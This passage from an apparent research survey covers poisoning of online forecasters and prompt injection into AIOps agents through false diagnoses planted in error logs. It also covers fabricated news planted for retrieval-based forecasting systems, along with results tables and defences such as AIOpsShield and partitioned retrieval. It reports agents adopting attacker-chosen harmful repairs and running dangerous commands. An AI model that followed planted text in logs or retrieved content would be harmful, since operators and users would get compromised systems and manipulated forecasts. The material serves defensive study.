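The threshold is lower when the learner updates after every example. An attack a third as strong is then enough to bring the average parameters to the halfway point, because the attacker can tailor each alteration to one example. The parameters also fluctuate more, so accuracy falls gradually instead of in a single step. An attacker who can reach only a tenth of the labels in large batches needs ten times the strength. Margiotta and colleagues saw similar collapses when networks learned to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and cats from dogs. Their theory assumes a learner without defences and independent examples, but traffic readings from neighbouring hours are far from independent.

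A capacity forecaster outputs a number, but capacity either runs out or doesn't, so the forecaster can have a threshold too. If the attacker's devices go silent in a fraction q of the hours, θ settles at about 100 − 40q, and the capacity reserved after an honest reading is about 110 − 20q. Shortages follow only false readings when q is below 1/2, but also follow honest readings when q is above 1/2.

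In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) show that an unusually large change in the parameters is an unreliable sign of an attack, because it can mean either that the new batch is poisoned or that an honest batch is correcting a model poisoned earlier. They propose a test that compares two successive updates and cancels the influence of everything before them, and they prove that the model still converges if only a fixed number of batches are poisoned, however badly. But if the attacker shifts the data in a constant share of all batches, they prove that no method in the broad family they study, which limits how far each update can move the parameters, can guarantee convergence in every case. The poisoned batches look like a real change in the data, and a mobile network's forecaster has to adapt to real changes, such as a new office block or a holiday.

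### When a write is both kinds of manipulation

The attacker writes the false reading of 60 only once, but it is an inference-time manipulation in hour 2 and a training-time manipulation from hour 8. The retraining delay gives the operator six hours to delete the record and prevent the training-time manipulation.

In some systems, an attacker's inputs change the model almost immediately. Test-time adaptation updates a model's parameters on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, so that it keeps up with changing data. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) considers a model that attackers and ordinary users both query, where the attackers' inputs make later answers to everyone else worse. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that plants something close to a backdoor through live inputs alone. Inputs with the attacker's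 trigger get the attacker's label, while the distribution of answers to other inputs stays about the same. Keys inserted into ALEX while it is running also change its models with little delay.

Whether a false reading counts as poisoning or inference-time manipulation depends partly on how engineers arrange the software. It is poisoning if they store the running average as a parameter, and inference-time manipulation if they recompute the average from saved readings and feed it to a fixed model as an input, although both designs produce the same forecasts. For recovery, the label matters less than knowing every place where the reading remains, which may be the saved records, the parameters θ or both.

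### Decisions that shape later data

The network's own decisions can distort the records even without an attacker. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a lender whose later data covers only the loans that its model led it to approve.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses such loops with a simple formula. Suppose outcomes depend partly on a stable signal f*, such as the quality of a video, and partly on the model's own prediction, because a platform promotes the videos it expects people to watch. Retraining on these outcomes gives

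f(t+1) = αf* + βf(t),

where α and β are the strengths of the two influences. Each retraining multiplies any departure from the long-run prediction by β. After five rounds, 3% of an initial error is left if β = 0.5 and 59% if β = 0.9, while at β = 1.1 the error has grown by 61%. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can make the error fade even when β is above 1, although it also scales down the predictions. The result concerns an error present at the start. An attacker who distorts the data in every round in effect changes the signal, and retraining then converges to the false one.

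Capacity creates a loop of this kind when the network records only the traffic it carries. When demand exceeds capacity, the network records the capacity instead, and statisticians call that record censored. Chen, Huang and Liu (2026) prove in *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* that a forecaster which discards censored records drifts downwards, even if it starts at the correct average and still has some complete historical data. Treating censored records as true demand has a similar effect. Suppose demand is 80 half the time and 120 the other half, and the network reserves its average plus 10. Starting from the correct average of 100, it reserves 110, so it records 80s and 110s, which average 95. It then reserves 105, and the average keeps falling towards 90. Stock-control researchers call this the spiral-down effect, though *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) notes that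 a human manager would normally step in.

Censoring also slows recovery from an attack. In the earlier example of a network with steady traffic of 100, suppose the attacker's devices stay silent until θ has settled at 60. The forecasts are then accurate, and the log shows no errors. When the devices start sending again, the network reserves 70. If it could measure all the demand, including what it failed to carry, shortages would last 13 hours. If each record stops at the capacity, they last 24 hours, and the network fails to carry nearly three times as much traffic in total.

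The error log is unreliable during those 24 hours. It shows an error of 10 every hour, because a censored reading can never exceed the forecast by more than the spare capacity, but the true error in the first hour is 40. With no spare capacity, the log would show no error, and retraining would never correct the forecast.

More data does not solve this problem. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) compares a world where demand always equals the recording limit with one where it always equals some higher maximum. The records are identical however long they run, so any rule makes the same choice in both worlds and must be wrong in at least one. With a recording limit of 70, a maximum demand of 200, and a cost of 1 for each unit of shortage or excess, the expected extra cost is at least 65 in the worse of the two worlds.

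The operator usually knows when capacity has run out and can use that as a warning. Chen, Huang and Liu's system raises capacity more sharply the longer shortages continue, until it can measure the full demand again. In simulations on usage records from Alibaba's cloud, it cut service degradation by up to half compared with other methods. An attacker who can create demand might exploit such a rule to make the operator overspend. Chen, Huang and Liu did not test this attack.

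Some outcomes are complete but arrive late. A mobile network operator can check a forecast within minutes or an hour, but a cloud company that forecasts a 100-day workload may have to wait 100 days. If it retrains weekly, it will release about 14 new models before it can log the first forecast's error.

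## Log entries written by outsiders in automated IT operations

Most software systems keep text logs, and some of the text comes from outsiders, such as the name a visitor types into a login form. Operators have begun to use language models that read these logs, work out what has gone wrong and repair it. An outsider who gets a false explanation into the logs can therefore influence the repair.

### From alert to repair

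Operators collect telemetry in the form of logs, metrics and traces. Logs describe single events, such as a failed login. Metrics are measurements over time, such as errors per minute. Traces follow one request through all the programs that handle it. When something breaks, an engineer uses the telemetry to find the cause, then restarts a program, changes a setting or installs a different version.

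In an AIOps (AI for IT operations) system, a language model acts as an agent that investigates faults. An alert usually prompts the agent to request telemetry. It reads the telemetry, requests more, and finally submits a diagnosis and a proposed repair, which either a person or the agent carries out. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, for example, can restart services, resize machines and assign access rights, and then checks whether the fault is gone. Its incident response plans run without human approval by default, although Microsoft recommends requiring approval for incidents in production.

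The diagnosis is a prediction about which repair will end the fault, and the repair is an online decision that may be impossible to undo. In the ski-rental problem, the skier can't undo a purchase either, but she knows its price, B, and her robustness bound depends on B. The damage from a harmful repair has no known maximum, so the argument for her bound doesn't apply here.

### How an error message can carry a false diagnosis

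In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked such agents from outside. Their attacker can use only the system's public interface, such as a website. The attacker doesn't know which model or agent the operator uses, or which parts of a request end up in the telemetry, and can't edit existing records or change how the software writes new ones.

An attack program can get text into a system's logs by causing errors, which software records in detail to help engineers find faults. If someone on a social network tries to follow a user who doesn't exist, the log entry may include whatever name they typed. The program first explores the site to list the functions that accept input. It then sends faulty requests with the attacker's text in every field it can safely change. Against a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries containing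 the text.

The planted text gives a plausible cause for the errors and recommends a repair. In one example, the attacker blamed page-not-found errors on the web server's version and recommended an upgrade from a software source under the attacker's control. The faulty requests also caused enough real errors to set off an alert. The agent looked at several metrics, then read the web server's log and accepted the attacker's explanation and repair. It also added the server's exact version number, which was not in the planted text and might make the false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer.

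The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a flaw that lets them into the system. The server correctly rejects and logs each faulty request.

### Why a false diagnosis works better than a command

An agent can recognise a planted command to ignore its instructions, because the command conflicts with its task and does not belong in an error log. A planted false diagnosis does not conflict with the task, since the agent is still trying to stop the errors and the attacker gives it an easy explanation for them. To reject that explanation, the agent has to notice that it is wrong or that an outsider wrote it.

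Pasquini and colleagues tested this difference by putting ten standard command-style openings in front of the same kind of repair. They used the application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack, and tried each opening three times. None succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs and ignored it in 42.9%. In the remaining 3.6% it ran out of steps. (These percentages fit 28 runs, although ten openings tried three times should give 30.)

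In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found a similar pattern when GPT-4o mini read security logs. Each of their tests used 120 malicious entries. Direct commands never made the model label an attack harmless, but text falsely attributed to an administrator did so 68% of the time. When the model summarized the logs instead, text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict made it omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases.

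### The 180 runs

Pasquini and colleagues used all three applications in AIOpsLab, a public test suite for operations agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They tested two agents. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Flash also supervises the workflow and draws on past failures. Each agent ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. They tested three kinds of harmful repair in each setup, which made 36 combinations, and ran each combination five times.

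| Setting | Success rate | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 90% | 180 |
| Social network | 97% | 60 |
| Online shop | 92% | 60 |
| Hotel booking | 82% | 60 |
| ReAct agent | 91% | 90 |
| Flash agent | 89% | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 90 |
| Repair: add a malicious software source | 88% | 60 |
| Repair: weaken a setting | 88% | 60 |
| Repair: downgrade to a vulnerable version | 93% | 60 |

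A run counted as a success if the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted. Another language model judged whether it did, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The success rates therefore measure how often agents chose the harmful repair, not how often an attacker would go on to take over a system.

The breakdown of failures lists 20 failed runs, which would make the overall success rate 89% instead of 90%. In nine of those runs the planted text never reached the agent, so the agents' judgement explains only about half of the failures. The hotel site was the hardest to attack because outsiders could write only to the web addresses in its traces, where the encoding garbled the text. The attack usually worked in the online shop, even though 100 requests produced only about five or six tainted entries on average, compared with 75 in the social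 network.

Flash with GPT-4.1 was the most resistant pairing, but it chose the attacker's repair in 82.2% of its 45 runs. When this pairing inspected the systems on a schedule instead of responding to an alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

### Filters that look for commands

Operators can buy or download filters that scan a model's input for prompt injection. Pasquini and colleagues applied three of them to every line the agent received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the planted text. DataSentinel, a research system trained against simulated attackers that adapt to it, caught 15% of it. None of the filters raised a false alarm on clean lines.

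Log formatting also seems to hide planted text from filters. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, placed 32 attacks in realistic cloud logs, build records and error reports. Microsoft's filter caught one and Google's caught none, though both detected the same text when Shah removed the log formatting.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter built with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for screening a model's inputs and outputs, caught 189 of 200 attacks hidden in logs, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless lines. But the attacks came from collections of harmful requests, and the filter is instructed to block entries that contain commands and let through those that describe an event. A false diagnosis reads like a description of an event, so it might well get through. The filter also raised the median time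 per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds.

### Differences between models

Shah's main experiment compared eight models acting as debugging agents that could run commands. Each model faced each of the 32 attacks five times, and the test software intercepted every command before it could do harm. Some attacks were obvious commands and others imitated a company's repair instructions. The last column shows how often each model tried to run a dangerous command after reading logs with no attack in them.

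| Model | Ran the planted command (160 runs) | Ran any dangerous command (160 runs) | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs (50 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
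| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The choice of model matters a great deal. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never ran a planted command, ran other dangerous commands in 31 of the 160 attack runs and in none of the harmless ones. The planted text seems to have influenced the repairs it devised itself, even though it recognised an attack in 115 runs. Llama's 44% on harmless logs is a different problem, because a model that treats any repair mentioned in a log as an instruction is dangerous even without an attacker.

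Telling the models to investigate but not carry out repairs cut the share of runs in which they executed planted commands to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still executed them in 30%. The instruction limits what the agent does, but a person may still receive a false diagnosis and act on it.

A commercial product has had a similar weakness. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes how an outsider could put text into a request header that made Google's assistant display a phishing link when the operator asked it about the logs. The operator saw the planted text only on opening the entry's full details. Tenable reported the problem in December 2024, and by March 2025 Google had stopped showing clickable links in log summaries. This change blocked the phishing link, but it doesn't prevent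 the assistant from reading and repeating a false explanation.

### Genuine records with an outsider's words in them

A digital signature is a code computed from a record and a secret key. Checking it confirms that the key's holder produced the record and that nobody has changed it since. If the operator's server signs every log entry it writes, and the attacker tries to follow a user whose "name" is a false diagnosis, the server will sign an entry containing that name. The signature will be valid because the operator's own software produced the entry and nobody altered it.

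Signatures would expose some other attackers, such as an intruder who edited stored logs or a machine that sent forged entries without the key. Pasquini and colleagues cite earlier studies of attacks on automated defence systems in which the attacker already had that sort of access. The attacker they study doesn't need it, because the false text is in the record from the start.

An operator who lets an agent act on its logs trusts the origin of the records and also assumes that outsiders have not chosen any of the content to influence the diagnosis. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes customers of its operations agent responsible for connecting only data sources that are unlikely to carry prompt injection. A customer whose public website logs what visitors type can hardly guarantee that.

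Comparing different kinds of telemetry wouldn't reliably expose this attack either. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes checking that metrics, logs and traces are consistent, but warns that they can agree and still be wrong. In this attack they could agree because the errors are real and no metric would show that the explanation for them is false.

The agent lacks information about who chose each part of a record. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, recommend separating the fields that a cloud provider generates from those that a client supplies, and marking the client's text as data before passing it to a model. Their prototype doesn't yet mark the text. A signature could protect such labels from later tampering, but someone must first work out which label each part needs.

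Marking fields as untrusted may not be enough. When Pandey and Bhujang put tags around each field and told the model not to trust the contents, the imitation verdicts still spoiled 75% of summaries, down from 96%. Replacing suspicious phrases as well reduced this to 27%.

### Replacing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text whether or not it looks suspicious. Before deploying the agent, the operator runs the attack's exploration and error-causing programs against the system, with a unique harmless marker in place of the false diagnosis. Outsiders can write to any telemetry field where the marker appears. For each affected type of entry, a language model then writes a template that separates the outsider's text from the rest.

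When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the text in those fields with neutral names:

| Part of a log entry | Who determines it | What the agent reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and severity | The operator's software | Unchanged |
| Fixed wording, such as "user is not registered" | The programmer | Unchanged |
| Attempted username | The outsider | A placeholder, such as "User#12" |
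| Sender's network address | The outsider, within narrow limits | Unchanged |

The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that one username caused a hundred errors. The original log stays intact for human engineers. With 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the online shop, none of the repeated attacks succeeded.

This defence depends on the operator finding every field that outsiders can write to. The test gives little evidence of how hard that is. The attack and the defence used the same programs to explore the applications, so both would have missed any field that those programs missed. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the operator has the advantage, since it can read the source code and add missing functions by hand. That is reasonable for a stable system, but any new release may add log messages, so the operator would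 have to repeat the search. The templates can also fail on entries with no regular structure, and Pasquini and colleagues advise checking them by hand.

Another assumption is that the agent can do its job without the outsiders' text. Without any attack, Flash with GPT-4.1 completed 18 of 36 test runs on the original telemetry and 17 of 36 with AIOpsShield. This is encouraging, but the evidence is narrow. The 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a misconfigured network port, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. The agent also failed five of the tasks every time, with or without the defence. If an unusual character in a customer's name crashed a program, the placeholder would hide the character that the agent needed to see.

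AIOpsShield doesn't protect against false information that reaches the agent by other routes, such as a tampered tool. It also hides what outsiders write but not how often they cause errors, so an attacker can still distort the metrics, as in the mobile network, and perhaps prompt a needless restart.

### Repairs that can't be undone

An operator can also limit the harm from a wrong diagnosis by restricting what the agent may do. The tools of AWS's agent can open tickets and support cases but can't change anything else. Microsoft's agent can change resources but won't run delete commands. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that acts alone only on steps it can reverse, such as isolating an email. It needs a person's permission for irreversible steps, such as wiping data, and must supply a script for undoing each action it proposes.

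The command alone doesn't always make clear whether an action is reversible. An operator can reinstall the newer version of a program after a harmful downgrade, but can't recover secrets that an attacker copied in the meantime. Removing a malicious software source doesn't undo what software installed from it has already done. To stop these attacks, a rule like SENTINEL-RL's would have to classify actions by what an attacker could do before anyone reverses them.

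Koutidis and colleagues let their model choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as blocking a network address, disabling a user or deleting a file. Separate software checks the target's format and writes the actual command. The model therefore can't write a command to add a software source, but it can still pick the wrong action or target. For example, an attacker might get the model to disable an administrator's account.

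Checking the result afterwards may also fail, because the attacker's requests cause the errors. If the attacker stops sending them once the agent has made the repair, the error rate falls and the repair appears to have worked. Microsoft's agent also draws on its memory of past incidents, so a harmful repair that passed the check could guide later repairs. Pasquini and colleagues did not test either possibility.

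## Fabricated news retrieved by forecasting systems

A forecasting system built on a language model reads news from sources its operator doesn't control, whereas an operations agent reads logs that the operator's own software wrote. Anyone can publish a false article, which enters the model's context if the system retrieves it. This is an inference-time manipulation.

The cloud company that has to rent or reserve a server could use such a system to predict whether a new customer's workload will still be running in 100 days. The system would look for news about the customer's finances and plans.

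### From a question to a probability

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. A language model turns the question into search queries, and a program called a retriever searches the news archive for the articles that match best. The model reads the most relevant ones and makes several forecasts of the probability that the answer will be yes. The system then combines these into one forecast.

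Newer systems search more widely. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents research the question independently, each choosing its next search based on what it has found. A supervisor agent then runs further searches to settle disagreements among their forecasts. Finally, a statistical correction moves the probability away from 0.5, because language models tend to give forecasts that are too close to it. The AI company xAI uses a simpler design for its Grok system, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds). A model with search tools makes eight forecasts, and the system averages them.

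An operator can avoid false news by switching off search, but this makes the forecasts worse. Forecasters measure their errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.116 without search and 0.085 with it when it could not see the market's odds. Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though that comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024.

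### Text planted for a retriever to find

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that corrupts the collection of texts a language model searches before answering. A planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to return it, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. These requirements can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but supports no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two parts, one for each requirement.

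In one test, researchers planted five texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions, although the attacker had no access to the model or the retriever. The retriever gives the model the planted text as it answers the question, so the attacker, unlike one who plants documents in training data, doesn't have to change what the model learns. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number of planted texts to one per question.

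*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes an attack on agents that write reports from web searches. For many common topics, the agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page could get the attacker's content retrieved in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic and cited in 38% to 51% of reports. The attacker didn't need to know how the user would word the question or what the agent would search for.

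Most of these attacks are meant to produce a particular answer or recommendation. To corrupt a forecast, an attacker only has to push a probability up or down, and the model can't check reports of a recent event against what it learned in training.

### One false article

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tests an attacker who knows the forecasting question and can publish a news article, but can't tamper with the model or the retriever or see the search queries. The article reports an invented event and contains no instructions to the model. Similar stories have reached real news services. In 2021, a fake press release announcing a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin raised Litecoin's price by about 30% before Walmart denied it.

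One test question asked how Disney's share price would change over five days. The Grok system forecast a rise of 1.4%. Zhang and Stadie then added an article to the archive about an invented $2.5 billion fine. The system found the article through its own search and changed its forecast to a fall of 2.4%.

Zhang and Stadie tested five models and eight systems on 183 questions about stock returns and 308 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, covering sports, politics and economic releases. Each system searched a fixed archive of genuine news from the two weeks before the forecast date. Five systems retrieve news once for each forecast, although one of them can repeat its search in a few steps. A sixth makes eight separate forecasts and reports the median, and the last two are re-implementations of the AIA Forecaster and the Grok system.

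Zhang and Stadie separated the effect of reading the article from the chance of finding it. In one set of tests they placed the article at the top of the material the model read, and in the other they added it to the archive and let the system search as usual. Their main measure was the reversal rate, the share of forecasts originally opposed to the attacker's direction that switched to it.

When single-retrieval systems read the false article, it reversed 82% of opposing forecasts on stock questions (75% to 97% across models) and 74% on prediction-market questions (73% to 77%). Chance accounts for some of these reversals. Running a system again without any false article reversed 17% of opposing stock forecasts, and 5% of those on prediction-market questions reversed when the search missed the article.

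As a control, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article that the system had not retrieved in the same position. The genuine article changed 22% of decisions on stock questions and 17% on prediction-market questions, compared with 64% and 52% for the false article, so the effect comes mostly from the invented claim rather than from adding a document. The control doesn't show that models are influenced more by false news than by equally relevant true news, because only the attacker's articles were written to answer the question. A report of a real $2.5 billion fine ought to change a forecast for Disney's shares also.

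### When the system has to find the article

The next table compares the two sets of tests. Its single-retrieval figures come from a system that combines keyword matching with a comparison of meaning, except the first stock figure, which is the average for all five single-retrieval systems.

| Questions and system | Reversals when given the article | Runs in which the search found the article | Reversals after the system's own search |
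| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stocks, single retrieval | 80% | 17% | 33% |
| Stocks, AIA Forecaster | 54% | 88% | 33% |
| Stocks, Grok system | 93% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports, single retrieval | 51% | 23% | 16% |
| Sports, AIA Forecaster | 31% | 88% | 22% |
| Sports, Grok system | 33% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics, single retrieval | 88% | 33% | 31% |
| Politics, AIA Forecaster | 63% | 98% | 63% |
| Politics, Grok system | 77% | 97% | 74% |
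| Economic releases, single retrieval | 83% | 28% | 30% |
| Economic releases, AIA Forecaster | 62% | 89% | 46% |
| Economic releases, Grok system | 69% | 83% | 57% |

The AIA and Grok systems found the article in about 90% of runs, because they word their many searches differently and at least one usually returns it. They also read more passages, so the article was one of about 22 for each agent instead of one of five. This lowered the reversal rate, but not enough to offset how often they found the article. On political questions, the two systems reversed at least twice as many forecasts as the single-retrieval system.

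Both systems had a reversal rate of 33% on stocks, but for different reasons. The single-retrieval system rarely found the article, so most of its reversals were due to chance, whereas the AIA Forecaster usually found it.

In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor wrote that only one report described the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of the 300 runs where the researchers supplied the article.

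The re-implementations searched archives of only about 2,900 to 4,500 passages instead of the live web. A false article would face more competition on the web, so the 90% figure may be too high for the commercial systems.

### A larger archive and more articles

Forecasting systems can retrieve a false article even from a large archive. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added false articles to a collection of 17.4 million news articles, and their forecasting systems retrieved 84% of the false ones. The systems followed Halawi and colleagues' design and used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. False articles scored an average of 5.8 out of 6 on the relevance filter, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones, because an article written to answer the forecasting question looks highly relevant.

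Lu and Zhang asked 500 questions with known outcomes and varied the number of false articles per question. The attacker always wanted the answer to be yes, so the flip rate in the next table is the share of forecasts initially below 0.5 that moved above it.

| False articles per question | Flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |

These small models are also unstable without an attack. Five balanced articles on the same topic flipped 30% of forecasts towards yes, so false content accounts for about 44 percentage points of the 74%.

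Extra false articles made less difference to Zhang and Stadie's single-retrieval system. When the archive held eight versions of a story instead of one, the chance that the system retrieved at least one version rose from 21% to 28%. The system read only five passages, while Lu and Zhang's basic forecaster kept up to ten articles, so extra false articles could make up more of what that forecaster read.

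A more selective forecaster can end up with a larger share of false articles. Lu and Zhang's best forecaster kept at most five articles and was told to treat speculative reports sceptically. It was more accurate than the basic version when there was no attack. During the attack, however, about 3.7 of its five articles were false, compared with 4.1 of ten for the basic version, and its flip rate was slightly higher, at 77%.

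The same articles shifted forecasts almost identically whether they were labelled as coming from major news agencies or from obscure websites.

### Confident forecasts from doubtful evidence

Zhang and Stadie also showed the models each passage on its own and asked whether it was fabricated. The models labeled 98% of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. Without information about recent events, a model can't easily distinguish a surprising true story from an invented one. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, the models identified it 94% of the time, but a forecasting system in real use isn't told how many of its passages are false, if any.

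Conflicting evidence doesn't make the models hedge either. In one test, a model read two invented stories about Texas Instruments, one about a large supply contract and one about an antitrust lawsuit. It forecast that the shares would rise by 4.0% when the contract story came first and fall by 6.5% when the lawsuit story came first. When models read two opposing false articles, 83% of their 614 written explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction. An operator therefore can't treat a confident forecast as a sign that the evidence agreed.

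### Harm that average accuracy hides

Zhang and Stadie counted each of the single-retrieval systems' stock forecasts as correct if it predicted the direction the market later moved.

| Attacker's direction | Questions | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turned out right | 96 | 46% | 86% |
| Turned out wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |
| All | 183 | 48% | 52% |

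The attacker chose a direction without knowing the outcome and was right about half the time. The forecasters had also been right about half the time, so following the attacker hardly changed their average accuracy. But anyone trading on the attacked forecasts would mostly have been betting in the direction the attacker chose.

The average stays the same only if the attacker guesses about as well as the forecaster. Share prices over a few days are very hard to predict, so an attacker can easily match the forecaster. If a forecaster was right 80% of the time and an attacker pushed all its forecasts in random directions, its accuracy would visibly drop. When Lu and Zhang's attacker always argued against the original forecast, their best forecaster's Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37. An attacker whose guesses are usually right can improve a forecaster's record while controlling what it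 predicts. When the attacker always argued for no, the score improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177, because the answer to 85% of the questions was no.

### Trust based on a track record

An operator might set the trust parameter λ from past accuracy. Yoshinaga and Kawase (2026), in *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio*, build on a formula that supports this. If a prediction is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst possible expected ratio is

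(1 − δ) × consistency + δ × robustness.

Suppose the skier has a forecast of a long season. The ski-rental rule's consistency is 1 + λ and its robustness is 1 + 1/λ, so the expected ratio is at most

1 + (1 − δ)λ + δ/λ.

The bound on the expected ratio is smallest when λ is the square root of δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the probability that the forecast is wrong. At 90% accuracy, λ should be 1/3, which gives an expected ratio of at most 1.6 and a robustness bound of 4. At 98%, λ should be 1/7, which lowers the bound on the expected ratio to 1.28 but raises the robustness bound to 8. A more accurate forecasting record therefore justifies accepting a greater loss if the forecast is wrong.

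Past accuracy is a poor guide to what an attacker will do, and it may change little during an attack. If a forecaster is right 90% of the time and an attacker makes two in every hundred forecasts wrong, accuracy falls to 88% at worst. With B = 100, the operator would respond by moving the purchase from day 34 to day 37, which gives little protection if the two attacked forecasts concern its largest contracts.

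Software can also adjust λ automatically. *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) shows how to learn λ from a sequence of past cases and, in the long run, do about as well as the best fixed value. This comparison covers the whole sequence, so a few damaging attacks late in a long record otherwise without attacks may have little influence on λ.

Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, base trust on each forecast instead. They assume a calibrated predictor, which means that 90% of the cases to which it gives a 90% probability turn out to be yes. If the predicted probability v of a long season is above 0.8, the skier rents for B × √((1 − v)/v) days and then buys. Otherwise she rents for B days before buying. With a calibrated predictor, the expected ratio is at most 1.8.

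Under this rule, a false article can change both the forecast and the amount of trust. In one of Lu and Zhang's examples, five false articles raised the predicted probability of insolvency for the cryptocurrency company Tether from 0.15 to 0.95. If false news changed the forecast of a long workload by the same amount, the cloud company would rent for about 23 days instead of 100 before reserving a server. If the workload then ended, the company would pay about 123, when renting alone would have cost 23.

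Calibration doesn't prevent this, because it is also an average. A few corrupted forecasts hardly affect it, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Shen and colleagues offer some protection by letting the operator assume a larger calibration error than the one measured. With an assumed error of 0.1, the ratio never exceeds about 4.3 even if the forecast is wrong, but the expected cost is higher when the predictor is sound.

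### Filtering passages and splitting the archive

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences that act on the retrieved news. In the first, passage filtering, the forecasting model checks each passage separately and removes any it classifies as fabricated. With one false article, filtering cut reversals on stock questions from 74% to 23%, close to the rate expected by chance. It removed almost every false article, but also about a third of the genuine passages.

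The second is partitioned retrieval, which builds on a method from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The method divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers in a way that limits any one group's influence. For some questions, it can be proved that a limited number of false passages can't spoil the answer, whatever they contain. On one set of questions, the method was 71% accurate without an attack, and the proof covered 38% of the questions.

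In Zhang and Stadie's version, the operator splits the whole archive into eight parts. The forecaster runs eight times, searching a different part each time, and the system reports the median forecast. The AIA and Grok systems also combine several forecasts, but all their agents can find the same false article.

To see why separation helps, suppose five runs have honest forecasts of 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.40, and a false article changes the forecast of any run that reads it to 0.95.

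| Runs that read a false article | The five forecasts | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.38, 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.38, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.38, 0.40, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.38, 0.40, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

If most runs retrieve no false articles, the median stays within the range of those runs' forecasts. It can still cross 0.5 if those forecasts lie on both sides of 0.5, so the defence works best when they agree. Once most runs have retrieved false articles, the attacker controls the median.

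An attacker can get past either defence when it is used alone. Copies of a false story may end up in several parts of the archive, and a filter often misses a genuine article with one fact changed. Using both defences together kept reversals to 11% or less with four planted articles, compared with the 9% that a rerun with no attack would reverse. With sixteen planted articles, reversals rose to 18%, which counted as a failure under a rule Zhang and Stadie set in advance. That result comes from only 42 questions, so the true rate could be quite different.

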